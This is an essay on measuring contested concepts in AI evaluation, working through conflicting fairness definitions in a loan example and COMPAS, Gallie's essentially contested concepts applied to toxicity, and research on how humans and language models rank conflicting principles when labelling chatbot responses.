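When people mean different things by "fair", the category itself can look blurred. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for loans, and 60 people in group A would repay, compared with 30 in group B. In both groups, a lender approves 90 percent of the people who would repay and 10 percent of those who would not. The error rates are equal, but the lender approves 58 people in group A (54 + 4) and 34 in group B (27 + 7). People who define fairness as equal error rates would call this fair, while people who define it as equal approval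 rates would not.

Someone who thinks fairness requires equal selection rates will object to this. To equalize them, the lender could approve 46 people from each group. But even if it knew exactly who would repay, it would then refuse 14 reliable applicants in group A and approve 16 unreliable ones in group B, so the error rates would no longer be equal.

This conflict is not peculiar to these numbers. If t is the share of reliable applicants whom the lender approves, f is the share of unreliable ones, and both are the same in each group, then:

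gap in approval rates = (t − f) × gap in repayment rates

Here the gap is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, the difference between 58 and 34 percent. The gap disappears only if the groups repay at the same rate, or if t equals f, which would mean the lender's decisions were unrelated to repayment.

Suppose ten raters judge whether two lending policies are fair. Five take "fair" to mean equal error rates and five take it to mean equal selection rates. The five who call the first policy fair call the second unfair, and the other five do the reverse, so each policy gets a soft label of 0.5. A model that gives both policies 0.5 matches the raters perfectly. But none of the raters is unsure, and all ten would agree if researchers asked separately about error rates and selection rates.

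In an audit, researchers could label the same policies separately for each meaning of "fair" and test whether the model's activations distinguish the two. If they do, the model represents both meanings and combines them only in its use of the word. The same test might work for "harmful", which can refer to how bad an outcome would be or how likely it is.

This kind of dispute arose over a real system, COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists called it unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its maker replied that a high score was equally likely to be right for both groups. Researchers then proved that no such system can satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. The same conflict appears in the loan example, where equal error rates mean that 93 percent of approved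 applicants in group A would repay, but only 79 percent in group B. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the dispute over COMPAS was about values, though both sides argued in mathematical terms.

*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) offers a way to make such assumptions visible by dividing a judgment of unfairness into the harm or benefit at stake, the morally arbitrary factors that should not affect it, and the morally decisive factors that may. In the loan example, both sides regard approval as the benefit and group membership as arbitrary. Those who want equal error rates consider the ability to repay decisive, while those who want equal selection rates consider no factor decisive. Raters could answer questions about each part separately, which would show what they disagree about, though it wouldn't end the disagreement.

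### Whether toxicity is an essentially contested concept

Some disputes continue even after everyone understands the different meanings. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) argued that certain concepts inevitably cause endless disputes about their proper use, and that these disputes can still be reasonable. He imagines a bowling championship with no points and no judges. Some supporters admire speed, others direction or spin, and each group sincerely maintains that its team plays best.

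Gallie sets seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. The table shows whether fairness and toxicity meet each one, though several of the answers are open to dispute.

| Condition | Fairness | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| It credits a valued achievement | Yes | No, it names a fault |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes | Yes, if a fault can count, such as insult, threat and contempt |
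| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes | Yes |
| It can change with circumstances in unpredictable ways | Yes | Yes, as words gain and lose their power to offend |
| Each side knows that others dispute its use | Usually | Among people who write policies, but perhaps not among raters |
| All sides recognize a shared original example | Arguably | Doubtful |
| Competition between the uses helps to develop the achievement | Plausibly | Doubtful |

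Fairness is close to social justice, one of Gallie's examples. The essay describes just two rival versions of social justice. One rewards merit, and the other distributes goods so that everyone who cooperates can live decently.

Toxicity fails the first condition as Gallie worded it. One could restate toxicity as the absence of something valuable, such as respectful discussion, and people do disagree about how much respectful discussion depends on courtesy, frankness or safety. The last two conditions would still be difficult to meet. Gallie uses them to distinguish contested concepts from "radically confused" ones, where one word covers two or more ideas that nobody would dispute if they were kept apart. The inconsistent labels in older abuse datasets suggest that "toxic" is at least partly confused in this sense.

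Researchers could test whether raters disagree because the word "toxic" is confused or because the concept is contested. They could ask raters separately whether a comment is insulting, threatening or likely to drive people away, show them how their uses of "toxic" differed, and then ask again whether the comment is toxic. If raters accept that it is toxic in one sense but not in another, the word was confused. If they still defend their own use as the right one and give reasons, the concept is contested.

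Jacobs and Wallach use "essentially contested" more loosely than Gallie does, for any construct with several understandings that depend on context and sometimes conflict. Toxicity easily fits that definition. But not every label for a contested concept is acceptable. Gallie requires each side to have respectable arguments and evidence, and a rater who finds a friendly greeting offensive only because of its dialect has neither.

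### Where written principles run out

Many developers give their models general principles instead of detailed rules, which leaves more room for judgment. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call this room "alignment discretion". They studied two datasets of paired chatbot responses, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. For each pair, GPT-4o judged which response, if either, better followed each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful", "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech".

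The 21 principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs. In the rest, either every principle that favored a response favored the same one, or no principle favored either. When the principles conflict or none favors a response, whoever labels the pair decides. Adding principles would leave fewer pairs without guidance, but Buyl and colleagues expect it would also create more conflicts.

Even when the principles agreed, the human labels went against them in 28.9 percent of pairs in HH-RLHF and 14.4 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were largely free to follow their own intuitions, so their labels are descriptive and cannot count as violations of principles they were never given. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what some principles required. Its own choices went against the agreed principles less than 1 percent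 of the time, but that doesn't show it read the principles correctly, because it also decided what they favored.

Where principles conflicted, Buyl and colleagues counted how often each one matched the annotator's choice, then ranked the principles with a method like the one used for chess ratings. In the human labels for HH-RLHF, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty ranked high, while helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked low. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 mostly ranked democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views highest. The table shows the percentage of pairs of principles that each annotator ranked in the opposite order to the general human labels. A random ranking would average 50 percent.

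| Annotator | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B reward model, trained on the human labels | 14% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 16% |
| Llama-3 8B language model, after training with a reward model | 71% | 52% |
| People asked only which response was more helpful | – | 26% |
| People asked only which response was safer | – | 32% |

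The last two rows make the differences between models and people harder to interpret. Asking people a narrower question changed their ranking about as much as replacing them with GPT-4o did. A difference between a model's ranking and the human one may therefore come from a different interpretation of the question rather than different priorities. The human ranking also combines the choices of many crowdworkers, so it may not match the ranking of any one of them.

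The reward model reproduced the human ranking fairly well, but the language model trained with it did not. In HH-RLHF, the language model's ranking already differed from the human one by 69 percent before this training, and the training hardly changed it. So a developer can't show that the final chatbot copies people faithfully by showing only that the reward model does.

Buyl and colleagues tested the language models by asking them to choose between two finished responses. Razeghi (2026) points out in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that a chatbot in use has other options, such as asking what the user means or refusing to answer, and that a test with fixed responses can't measure how often it takes them. When a user asks for a joke about people from Eastbrook, for example, a chatbot might ask whether the joke is for a friend from the town.

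Razeghi also recommends recording why one principle overrode another, as a judge does in a written opinion. For the Eastbrook joke, a developer would have to state whether helpfulness or avoiding insults to a group takes priority, and why. Users could then challenge that decision directly, which they can't do if the developer says only that the model reflects how people disagree.
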